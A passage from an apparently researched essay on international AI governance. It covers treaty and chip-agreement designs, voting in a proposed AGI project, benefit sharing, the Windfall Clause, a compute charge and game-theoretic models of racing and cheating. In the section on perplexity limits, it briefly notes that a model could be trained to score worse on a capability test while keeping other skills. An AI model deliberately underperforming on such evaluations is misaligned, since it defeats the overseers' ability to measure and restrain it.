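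Belfield anticipates the complaint that his chip agreement would divide the world unfairly, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did. He mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that might resent it. He answers that the United States already restricts chip exports and will continue to, whereas an agreement would at least give excluded states a way to qualify.

This is a good reason for an excluded state to prefer the agreement to the present controls, but it does not answer the complaint that exporters would have little to fear if they broke the rules themselves. The offer has also become less plausible since 2024. The United States has agreed to let China buy some better chips in return for a share of the revenue, so it may prefer to trade access for money or diplomatic favours rather than safety commitments.

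### One project with a monopoly

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes putting the most advanced AI work under a single organisation. It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other states, including China, could join later.

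Members would need the project's permission to train any model outside it with more than 10^27 FLOP, twice the compute used to train Grok 4. They would also have to accept checks that an approved model was not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the leading companies would have passed the limit around the end of 2025, so it would probably restrain them now and most followers later.

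The project would have no such ceiling. It would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise take place. Forethought argues that a project far ahead of everyone else could slow down at the most dangerous moments. Much of the restraint would fall on leading companies without a contract and on every state outside the project. The United States would give up the freedom to build AGI alone but gain a large share in a monopoly.

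The United States would also have most of the votes, because shares in the project would determine voting power and it would hold 52%. The other founders would hold 15% between them, countries that kept the rules would get 10%, and investors could buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States could provide by itself. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

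Companies could buy shares but could not vote. If they bought the whole 23% and nobody else received those votes, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5%, and could reach two thirds alone. The other founders would then depend on the second condition, that six of the nine must agree, which lets any four block a major decision. Forethought includes this rule in its main proposal, but the draft treaty in its appendix requires only two thirds of the votes. If a real treaty left the rule out, the allies could lose their only formal veto, although they would still have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres.

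Forethought acknowledges that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. It argues that such a group may still be the only feasible way to give other countries some control, because the likely alternative is American dominance. That argument is stronger for the allies than for China, which could join only on terms already set by its main rival. Forethought is also unsure about the plan as a whole and worries that it could concentrate power or lead to incompetent decisions.

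Belfield suggests a similar joint project, but expects the United States to make the decisions and only inform or consult its allies. By comparison, letting four allies block a major decision would be a considerable concession. Both plans fall well short of the equal partnership between the United States and China that Goldstein and Salib propose.

### Limits proposed by the leading companies

The companies have begun to suggest limits on themselves. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if necessary, according to Fortune (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed. In September Pachocki argued in an essay that companies could not safely keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. He wanted mandatory standards but, according to The Rundown AI, gave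 no number that would trigger a pause.

Sam Altman and a co-author called for coordinated action, which could include slowing frontier development, in the blog post that set out OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher, The Decoder reported. A binding limit would still need a numerical threshold. Companies could base it on what a model can do instead of how much compute they used to train it. One possible measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text.

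A tester gives the model a passage it has not seen and records the probability it assigned to each word that actually came next. (In practice, models predict fragments of words.) If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 to four successive words in a text. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. This is the same average uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity on an agreed set of texts.

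A perplexity limit has one clear advantage over a compute ceiling because it would stop the leader and a follower at the same level of ability, at least in predicting text. An equal compute limit can stop a follower with inefficient methods at a lower level than the leader. But models overtook people at predicting text years ago, so human performance gives no obvious place to set the limit.

Perplexity also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Companies increasingly use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. This can make it a much better programmer without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A perplexity limit could therefore push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning. They might also find ways to game the limit, for example by training a model to make slightly worse predictions while preserving most of its other skills.

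These are serious objections to the measure, but not to the idea of a limit, since companies could agree on a different test.

A limit near the frontier restrains the leading company first, but it may still preserve that company's rank. Suppose a company may pass the limit once it has shown that its safeguards are good enough, which takes every company three months. Suppose also that a follower is four months behind the leader. The leader reaches the limit, waits three months and moves on. The follower arrives a month later and also waits three months, so it is still four months behind.

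If the leader's demonstration lifts the limit for everyone, the follower never has to wait, and the gap shrinks to one month. If the follower must make its own demonstration, it might need six months while a leader with a large safety team needs only two, and the gap would grow to eight. The follower therefore has a strong interest in being allowed to use the leader's safety work to pass. Under a fixed ceiling, the leader would have to stay at the ceiling until the follower caught up.

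In *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, Görgen (2026), an adviser to Brazil's government, criticises the institutions that the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI proposed in June and July 2026 as "pre-designed by the regulated". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded body that would receive new models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an American-led forum that would set world standards and give access to the technology only to those who followed them. Görgen fears that such bodies would look after their members and leave everyone else with the consequences.

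His criticism fits Altman's forum well, which would mainly constrain those behind. It is less convincing against Amodei's plan for mandatory testing, which would cover Anthropic's own models.

### Who would owe what

| Design | Restraint | Disclosure | Transfer | Who decides | Who can veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | No training above 10^24 FLOP; limits on research | Chips, training code and data | None required | United States and China | Either of them |
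| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Pause if a model's risk is unacceptable | Audits of models, security and management | None required | AI safety institutes | Nobody formally; a state could fail to enforce a pause |
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | National regulators may refuse risky runs | Reports, monitoring and eventually inspections | Shared benefits; chip sales to compliant states | National regulators, under common standards | Not specified; chip exporters have the most leverage |
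| Forethought's project | No training above 10^27 FLOP outside it without permission | Oversight of approved outside runs | Some profits and access to models | Members, with 52% of votes for the United States | The United States; any four other founders on major decisions |

Only the MIRI draft would make both leading states limit training to well below the level their companies have already reached. It also gives those two states the most control over everyone else. A strict ceiling may require this control, since neither state would be likely to accept such a large sacrifice under rules that other countries could change.

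In each of the treaty designs, the United States could avoid or block a decision against its own developers, either by a formal veto or by leaving enforcement to its own officials. Keynes made a similar concession when he left the final decision about a creditor's policies to the creditor, but a creditor that ignored the Clearing Union's advice would at least have paid a small charge.

Proposed treaties impose duties of transfer less often than duties of restraint or disclosure, and mainly where the leading states would get something in return, such as wider acceptance of their control over chips or of a monopoly on AGI. Under the MIRI draft and the conditional treaty, followers would give up or delay frontier development with no promised share of the leaders' earnings from existing models.

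## Could leaders be obliged to share AI's benefits?

The treaty drafts mostly specify what leaders must stop or disclose, and seldom require them to give anything. Yet many governments behind the frontier want access to AI more than limits on it. Benefit sharing is any deliberate effort to widen that access. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), divides it into three forms.

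| Form | Examples | Can the leader take it back? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development resources | Computing power, data, training methods, courses for engineers | Rented computing power, yes; knowledge and delivered chips, no | Each is of little use without the others |
| Access to models | Cheaper subscriptions, subsidies, open-weight models | Models on the developer's servers, yes; downloaded models, no | Users need electricity, internet access and skills |
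| Money | A share of profits or taxes, company shares | Future payments, yes; past payments, no | Someone must decide who receives and spends it |

Dennis and colleagues also describe three motives for sharing AI's benefits: economic growth in poorer countries, those countries' ability to develop and regulate technology for themselves, and the leading states' own foreign policy. The motives can conflict. Cheap subscriptions to an American model may help a country's economy while making it more dependent on the United States, and an American official might count that dependence as a second advantage. Money is the most flexible benefit to share, since the recipient can spend it on AI or on something it needs more.

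### Gifts and duties

A leader that shares AI's benefits voluntarily can stop whenever it likes, but one that has agreed to a duty to share them can stop only by breaking a promise that others may be able to enforce.

OpenAI once capped its investors' returns, with the earliest investors limited to 100 times their investment, and planned to give anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap in October 2025, although the non-profit kept about a quarter of the shares. People in poor countries who might have benefited had no contractual right to object. Governments' promises can be just as weak. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to spend 0.7% of national income on aid, but only five of 31 exceeded it in 2023.

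A legally binding duty can also achieve little if its terms are vague. Since 1995 the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, TRIPS, has required rich members to give their companies incentives to transfer technology to the least developed countries. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests the agreement's transfer provisions as a model for AI. But TRIPS sets no minimum for the incentives or for the amount of technology transferred, so a rich country can comply by doing very little. A useful duty would have to specify how much is owed, to whom, and who can demand it.

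Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) also make a moral case for a duty to share benefits, arguing in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They contrast the Chamberlen family of London, who kept the obstetric forceps secret for over a century, with Volvo, which let every carmaker use its three-point seat belt without paying. They give five grounds for the claim: human rights, the good that technology could do, the luck of where people are born, the shared body of knowledge behind every invention, and injustice in the world economy.

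Gabriel and Kasirzadeh admit that the human rights argument has limits. It is strongest when people need a technology, such as a medicine during an epidemic, to secure something essential. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do not think most uses of AI meet that test yet. The argument also weakens once people's basic needs are met. The other arguments apply more widely, but none of them establishes how much a particular company or state owes.

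### What followers ask for and what they are offered

Governments without frontier models have mainly asked for money, computing power and training. In April 2025 African governments meeting in Kigali proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent, drawing on public, private and charitable money. In February 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion global fund for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. His proposed fund is less than 0.5% of what the largest American technology companies are expected to spend on compute clusters this year. Both funds would rely on voluntary contributions.

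Many of these governments also want control. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, say that such governments stress sovereignty and sustainable development, but that these aims barely influence the leading states' decisions.

The United States mostly offers to sell AI technology to other countries. A presidential order of July 2025 set up a programme to export complete packages of American chips, models and applications, with help from government lenders. That November the Commerce Department let two foreign companies each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. One company is in the United Arab Emirates and the other is in Saudi Arabia, both countries rich enough to pay for them.

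American help for poorer countries has been much smaller. According to Dennis and colleagues, the US export bank approved less than $8 million in financing for AI purchases by low- and middle-income countries between January 2020 and September 2023. In 2024 the State Department announced a $100 million partnership with AI companies. The next administration closed the main American aid agency, USAID, in July 2025, which shows how quickly a government can withdraw this kind of support.

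China offers more of its technology for free. Its companies publish many of the best open-weight models, though they could stop releasing new ones. The government has also promised training workshops for developing countries, and in 2024 it sponsored a non-binding UN resolution on helping them build AI skills and infrastructure, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote. Neither leading state has accepted a legal duty to provide a fixed amount of money, computing power or access.

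### The Windfall Clause

The most detailed proposal for a binding duty applies to companies. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that an AI company sign a contract, before it is very profitable, to give away a rising share of any extreme profits. The company would sign with an organisation that would distribute the money and could sue if the company didn't pay.

The payments depend on the company's annual pre-tax profit as a share of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues offer the following brackets as a sketch. The dollar figures assume world output of about $120 trillion.

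| Profit as a share of world output | In dollars | Share owed on profit within the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

In 2020, Saudi Aramco was the only company whose profits reached the second bracket. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned nearly $160 billion before tax in 2025, so it would now reach that bracket too. It would owe about $400 million, or a quarter of 1% of its profit. A company that earned 2% of world output, or $2.4 trillion, would owe $251 billion, more than all the official aid rich countries gave in 2024.

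No major AI company had signed a windfall clause by the start of 2025, according to the outcome of the forecasting question *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause by 2025?* (AABoyles, 2020). There is no public sign that any has signed one since.

American company law probably doesn't stop directors from promising to share a windfall from AI. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that directors can legally make this promise because a windfall is unlikely, so the promise costs shareholders little on average and may win goodwill. This argument weakens as a windfall becomes more likely.

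A signatory could also try to reduce its reported profit. O'Keefe and colleagues would count the profits of subsidiaries and other affiliates, which closes one loophole. A company that spends nearly everything it earns on data centres is harder to deal with, because it could become extremely powerful while reporting little profit. O'Keefe and colleagues consider basing payments on market value instead, but a company might then owe money in a year when it made a loss.

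The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* objects that the clause takes effect only after AI has concentrated wealth to an extreme degree. This criticism is fair if the clause is treated as a complete policy. The 1% bracket starts earlier, but it is meant mainly to establish the habit of paying.

The clause also leaves open who would get the money. If the $251 billion went to everyone equally, each person would receive about $31. If each UN member state received the same amount, Tuvalu would get about $130,000 per person and India less than a dollar. The Future of Life Institute supports work on a "Windfall Trust", a fund in which everyone on earth would have a share.

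Companies have recently become more willing to discuss sharing their wealth, but mostly with Americans. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that leading AI companies give 5% of their shares to American public funds, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*. President Trump said in June that he would ask AI executives about "giving back" to the public, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs its AI destroys*. In October Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, according to Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public*.

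Zuckerman (2026) suspects in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that the companies may want insurance against regulation. If so, a national fund would serve them better than a global one, because their own government has the most power to regulate them. A national fund would also give that government a financial reason to let them grow.

### Letting the world buy shares

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests wide ownership instead of donations. Under the proposal in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025), people, pension funds and governments around the world could buy shares in the companies developing AGI. Even rival states could invest, perhaps up to 20% for any one country.

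Owning shares would not necessarily bring much control. Bostrom gives an example with three classes of stock, which carry one, ten and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy the first class, while the others might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. If a company issued a billion one-vote shares and ten million 1,000-vote shares, the holders of the 1,000-vote shares would receive 1% of the profits and have 91% of the votes.

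For its part, the leading state would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell. Some data centres could be abroad, where other governments could seize them if the leading state broke its promise. But the promise on taxes might prevent that state from taxing extraordinary profits to pay for benefit sharing.

Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would own very little. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything, to compare his plan with an American government project. World stock ownership scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92, while a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96. His plan is therefore slightly less unequal, though both are very unequal.

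Investors also have to pay for their shares. If the price already reflects the profits the market expects, a Kenyan pension fund that buys them gains only if the company does better than expected. Wide shareholding therefore gives poorer countries an opportunity to invest, but it transfers wealth to them only if someone gives them the shares or sells them cheaply. The plan does have the advantage of being partly in place, since Alphabet and Meta are listed companies and Anthropic joined them in November 2026.

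### Paying states to accept safety rules

A leader might agree more readily to share benefits if it got something in return. Dennis and colleagues suggest that states could receive AI benefits in exchange for accepting safety standards, much as states that renounced nuclear weapons were promised help with nuclear energy. O'Keefe's Chips for Peace would work similarly.

Belfield points to biodiversity treaties as examples of such deals. Under the Nagoya Protocol, countries that provide genetic material from plants, animals or microbes are supposed to receive a share of the benefits from research on it. Rich countries have a similar reason to pay for AI safety abroad, because misuse of AI in a poorer country could harm them too. But Wiaterek and Snoeij find that countries providing genetic resources usually don't get the resulting benefits, such as products for use in a pandemic. The treaties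 are therefore good evidence that governments will sign this kind of bargain, but they give little reason to expect governments to honour it.

Deciding which side should act first is difficult, as it was in the Baruch Plan. A follower that closes its frontier programme may need years to rebuild it, while a leader can stop paying within a day. The follower would be safer if the leader paid in advance or handed over chips and knowledge it could not take back, but the leader would then risk paying a state that later broke the rules. If the leader alone decides whether the follower has complied, payment is still close to voluntary.

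### Selling permits to train

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes a limit on the total compute available for high-stakes training runs. Developers would need tradable permits for the compute they use. Independent evaluators would adjust the number of permits required for a run according to its risk. For a run using 5 units of compute, a developer with good safeguards might need 4 permits, and one with poor safeguards 7.5.

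If governments auctioned the permits, they could use the revenue to help poorer countries build AI infrastructure and audit models. Leading companies would probably pay the most, since they train the largest models. But they could also outbid everyone else, so the system might raise money for followers that use AI while shutting out those that want to build it. If governments instead gave permits away in proportion to past use, the leaders would receive a valuable asset and there would be no revenue to share.

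Each government might also keep the proceeds of its own auctions, as EU members mostly do with carbon permits. The payment to poorer countries would then need a separate promise. Christoph recognises that developers might split runs into smaller ones to stay below the threshold, and that high-stakes runs would be hard to define.

### An illustration: Keynes's charge applied to compute

As an illustration, suppose a treaty applied the form of Keynes's charge on large balances to computing power. Each state would pay 1% a year on the value of the AI chips on its territory above a quarter of the world total, and another 1% on the value above half. If s is the state's share of world AI compute and V is the value of all the world's AI chips, then

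annual charge = V × [1% × max(0, s − 0.25) + 1% × max(0, s − 0.50)]

Suppose the United States has 72% of the world's AI compute and China 10%, in line with Epoch AI's estimates. Suppose also that the world has the equivalent of 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, worth $30,000 each, so V is $600 billion. The United States would pay

$600 billion × 1% × (0.47 + 0.22) = $4.14 billion

The rule applies equally to every state, but only the United States is over the threshold, so China and everyone else would pay nothing. The charge would more than cover Guterres's $3 billion fund in its first year, but it is less than 1% of the value of the American chips. Like Keynes's original charge, it would raise some money without giving the leader much reason to change its behavior.

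A different threshold would change which states pay. If each state paid on any share of world compute above its share of world output, the United States, which produces about 26% of output, would still pay. China would not, but a small Gulf state with very large data centres might.

The United States could reduce its bill in several ways.

| American response | American share | Annual charge |
|---|---|---|
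| No change | 72% | $4.1 billion |
| Companies move 22 points of world compute abroad | 50% | $1.5 billion |
| Companies move 47 points abroad, spread over several countries | 25% | Nothing |
| The government relabels a quarter of American AI chips as military or ordinary computing | 66% | $2.8 billion |

In the last case, 18 of every 100 chips are not counted. The United States then has 54 of the remaining 82, and the charge applies to a smaller world total.

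Moving a chip out of the United States would at first save 2% of its value, or $600 a year, a little less than it might cost to power the chip. Companies would be unlikely to dismantle working data centres to save that much, but it could influence where they build the next ones if the government passed the charge on to them.

Some of this avoidance would be welcome. If American companies sold chips to followers, the American share would fall and the followers would have more computing power, much as Keynes wanted creditor countries to shrink their balances by importing more. But an American company could also lower the American share by building its own data centre in Brazil and renting it to American customers. Brazil would gain some jobs and perhaps some tax revenue, but little control over AI.

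The treaty could charge by the owner's nationality instead. American companies might then sell chips to foreign investors and rent them back. Counting subsidiaries together would not prevent this, because the buyers would not be subsidiaries. A tax on AI use would be harder to avoid by moving chips. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) favours such a tax, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, partly because countries with few chips could also collect revenue. Customers in those countries would probably bear some of the cost.

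### Whether markets will spread the benefits anyway

Dennis and colleagues identify five problems with benefit sharing: it may be redundant, impractical or dangerous, it may conflict with leading states' other goals, and it may become a tool for coercion.

There is good evidence that markets already spread much of AI's value. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded open-weight models, and the price of using a model of a given quality has fallen fast. But Dennis and colleagues found in early 2025 that a $20 monthly subscription to ChatGPT would cost at least a fifth of the average income in a low-income country, and that no leading developer charged less in poorer places. In August of that year, OpenAI introduced a plan in India for less than $5 a month, and it later offered the plan in many other countries.

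But companies have little reason to serve people who cannot pay or get online. About a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet access. Markets also spread models much more than they spread profits, which go to shareholders. The objection is therefore convincing against subsidising access where cheap models already exist, but weak against paying for electricity and internet connections or sharing extreme profits.

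### Whether sharing spreads danger

A model that helps a hospital find new drugs might also help someone make a weapon, and a leader cannot recall weights it has released. Sharing chips and training methods could also bring more developers to the frontier and pressure all of them to cut corners. Dennis and colleagues cite research suggesting that a follower might join a race it would otherwise have avoided, because the shared technology improved its chance of winning.

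These are good reasons to choose the form of sharing carefully. Funding clinics carries little of this risk, and so does sharing specialised tools for farming or detecting disease outbreaks. A developer can offer a more general model through its own servers, where it can block dangerous requests. The United States already shares orbital tracking data with China to prevent satellite collisions, so rivals can share information when an accident would hurt both.

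The safest ways to share AI's benefits also do the least for countries that want independence. A government that can use a model only on American servers, under American rules, does not gain the ability to build its own.

### Whether sharing becomes a tool of pressure

Sharing can deepen the dependency on foreign suppliers that Abecassis and colleagues describe. Dennis and colleagues add that a leader could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to lift the restriction in return for concessions. Leaders may share partly to gain this leverage, which makes them unlikely to give it up voluntarily.

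A legal duty would help, but a recipient would be safer with something the leader could not take back, such as downloaded models, chips on the recipient's own soil or money already paid. Leaders will be most reluctant to hand over those things if they think AI will determine military or economic power. In the 1970s, mining companies faced a similar demand under the law of the sea to equip a competitor, and their governments eventually had it removed.

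Some followers can bargain for better terms. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India, OpenAI's second-largest market, could use that position to demand both access to frontier models and help in building its own. Smaller countries would have to negotiate together or play American and Chinese suppliers against each other. Playing suppliers against each other can lower prices, but only while both want the customer and neither can make switching too costly.

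## When does a leader gain by joining, and when by defecting?

A leading state has little reason to accept a duty to share AI's benefits or restrain its companies unless it expects to do better with the agreement than without it. A simple model shows what this expectation depends on. Two states, a leader and a follower, compete for a prize worth 1, which stands for everything a state would gain by being first to build far more capable AI.

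Without an agreement, the leader wins with probability p and the follower wins otherwise. The race also has a probability r of ending in a disaster that destroys the prize. With an agreement, the leader gets a share s of the prize, the follower gets the rest, and the probability of disaster is q. The leader gains by joining if

s(1 − q) ≥ p(1 − r)

and the follower gains by joining if

(1 − s)(1 − q) ≥ (1 − p)(1 − r)

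Suppose the agreement gives the leader 60% of the prize and leaves a 5% chance of disaster. It is then worth 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 to the leader and 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 to the follower.

| Leader's chance of winning (p) | Chance of disaster in a race (r) | Race is worth, to the leader | Race is worth, to the follower | Who joins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.64 | 0.16 | Only the follower |
| 80% | 40% | 0.48 | 0.12 | Both |
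| 60% | 20% | 0.48 | 0.32 | Both |

The leader refuses in the first case because it is confident of winning and thinks the race is fairly safe. It joins if it thinks the race is twice as dangerous, or if its chance of winning falls to 60%. The follower joins in every case because its 40% share is at least as large as its chance of winning, and the agreement also makes disaster less likely.

Even in the first case, a 70–30 split would leave both states better off than a race, since the leader would accept any share above about 67% and the follower any share above about 17%. If the states agree about the odds, such a split exists whenever the agreement reduces the chance of disaster. A confident leader will therefore tend to prefer rules that preserve its rank, such as a proportional cut in training compute, over a fixed ceiling that lets the follower catch up.

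Disagreement about the odds of winning can make a deal impossible. If the leader puts its chance at 80% and the follower puts its own at 40%, the leader wants at least 67% of the prize and the follower at least 34%. Those shares add up to 101%, so no split satisfies both. American officials similarly misjudged their atomic monopoly in 1946.

The model probably understates the case for joining because it counts a disaster only as the loss of the prize, although a disaster could also kill many of the leader's own citizens. If the leader counts that extra loss as even half the value of the prize, it joins in the first case too. The model also leaves out the companies, which may want to race when their governments do not, and any third country that could overtake both states. It assumes the losing state gets nothing and nobody breaks the agreement.

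### The temptation to cheat

A state that has signed might do better still by racing in secret while the other side keeps its promise. In the third case in the table, suppose that a secret head start would raise a cheater's chance of winning by 30 percentage points and return the chance of disaster to 20%. If nobody noticed, the leader could expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 instead of 0.57. If the follower did notice, the agreement would collapse and the race would resume, which is worth 0.48 to the leader, less any penalty k. With a probability d of detection,

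value of cheating = (1 − d) × 0.72 + d × (0.48 − k)

With no penalty, the leader gains by cheating unless the chance of detection is at least 62.5%. A penalty of 0.1 lowers that threshold to about 44%.

The follower needs closer watching in this example because it would lose less if the agreement collapsed. A secret head start would raise its expected gain from 0.38 to 0.56, while a collapse would lower it to 0.32. It therefore gains by cheating unless the chance of detection is at least 75%, or about 53% with the penalty.

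The size of the gap matters because a head start is worth most in a close race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give the leader's chance of winning as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is the gap in capability and σ reflects uncertainty about what it takes to succeed. If two states are level, each has a 50% chance, and a head start of one σ raises the cheater's chance to 73%. A leader that is already three σ ahead has a 95% chance, and the same head start adds only three points. For a follower three σ behind, it adds about seven.

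A narrow gap between the leader and its rival makes the leader less sure of winning and so more willing to sign an agreement, but it also gives both sides more to gain by cheating afterwards.

A cheater gains more from the same delay in detection when progress is fast. Suppose two developers start with equal training compute, and one cheats undetected for four months while the other's compute stays constant. If the cheater's compute grows fivefold a year, it will end up with 1.7 times as much as its rival. If it doubles each year, the cheater will have 1.3 times as much.

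*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that the most stable agreement is the one under which defecting first adds least to a state's chance of winning. By that test, keeping both sides able to restart quickly could help, because the victim could respond before the cheater got far ahead. But it would also make the agreement easier for both sides to abandon.

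### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

If the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. A promise to slow down is then worth little without enforcement.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out when it does. Two identical countries each choose a cautious or an accelerated path to AGI. The first to arrive gets A, the other gets B, and both pay a cost c if either accelerates. A cautious country facing an accelerating one has a probability x of arriving first, which is less than half. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

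(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a cautious country has a one in four chance of beating an accelerating one. The left side is then 0.25 × 8 = 2. If the shared cost is 1, both countries accelerate. If it is 3, mutual caution becomes stable, because neither country would gain by accelerating alone. But mutual acceleration is stable too, since a country that expects the other to accelerate still prefers to accelerate too. Each country then has to convince the other that it will be cautious.

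*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls the race a trust dilemma for much the same reason. It argues that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing towards it would risk a great-power war and the loss of control over the system, so states that put survival first should prefer mutual restraint. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, and finds conditions for cooperation only after adding the cumulative risk of catastrophe to the model. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the size of the shared danger, which game theory cannot determine.

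Repetition often helps rivals cooperate, because each can punish the other later. It helps less here because the arrival of AGI would end the game. Abraham and colleagues consider countries that stick to one path until then, with a fixed chance h of AGI arriving each year. (They write the formula with the chance of its not arriving.) Mutual caution is stable if

h/(1 − h) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

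where C is a country's yearly return from AI while both are cautious and F is its return if it accelerates alone. In the example with a shared cost of 1, the bracket equals 1. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, caution needs to pay only about 0.05 a year more than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, caution has to pay a full 1 more. A country that expects the race to end soon has little future cooperation to lose.

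### Why a follower may be the first to break a pause

The two countries in this model are identical, so there is no leader or follower. In Roussel and colleagues' model, one state has a head start. Each state either pauses or races, and a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. The table uses their formulas for a winner-takes-all race with fairly low uncertainty. Each number is the harm from a catastrophe, as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

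| Starting position | Both race | Leader pauses, follower races | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The states are level | Below 1.6 | Never | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| The leader has an 88% chance of winning | Below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | Never | Above 3.6 |

When one state is well ahead, under some conditions it pauses and the follower does not. The leader can be careful and still probably win. The follower can cause a catastrophe only if it wins, which is unlikely, so the danger deters it less. A desperate follower may therefore take the risk even though it fears the same catastrophe as the leader.

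Roussel and colleagues conclude that racing dominates when the states are nearly level, but their formulas only partly support this. Level states can remain stuck in a race even if a catastrophe would be 8.9 times as bad as a win would be good. But they can also settle on a pause once that ratio reaches 1.6, whereas a pause requires a ratio of 3.6 when one state is clearly ahead. Trust therefore matters more when the states are nearly level.

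Rivals can also agree to pause more easily when the loser gets a share of the benefits. If the losing state got 30% as much as the winner, the cost at which evenly matched states could agree to pause would fall from 1.6 to 0.8. This is an argument for benefit sharing, because a state that will receive something either way has less reason to gamble on winning.

Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments founded from 2023. These are weak evidence of what governments would give up, since none of them limited what a leading state could build.

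### When knowing more makes things worse

The best-known model of an AI race seems to count against openness between rivals. In the version by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, the highest score wins, and the winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster. If every team knows where the others stand, the leading team chooses

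safety = Δ/e

up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e measures how much each team would hate to see another succeed. At the highest enmity they consider, e is 1 and another team's success is as bad as a disaster. A leader that is 0.6 ahead then has a 60% chance of avoiding disaster, but one that is only 0.2 ahead has a 20% chance, because it has to cut corners to stay in front.

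If capability can range from 0 to 1, two such teams have a 67% chance of disaster when both know each other's capability and their own, and a 50% chance when neither knows even its own. With five teams, the chances are about 83% and 80%. These percentages follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts. The more useful result is that close races, more teams and better information about rivals all increase the danger, with some exceptions.

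But Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose only once, so no team can respond to a rival. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and whenever the better firm's AI model gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing forever is no longer a stable outcome, and the firms can hold their models to the pace of safety research. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible.

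When the firms do settle on this slower pace, a firm that starts ahead may wait for the other to catch up, and then they advance together. The leader gives up its lead for greater safety, but only if it expects the other firm to slow down once they are level. In one example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout, so it races too.

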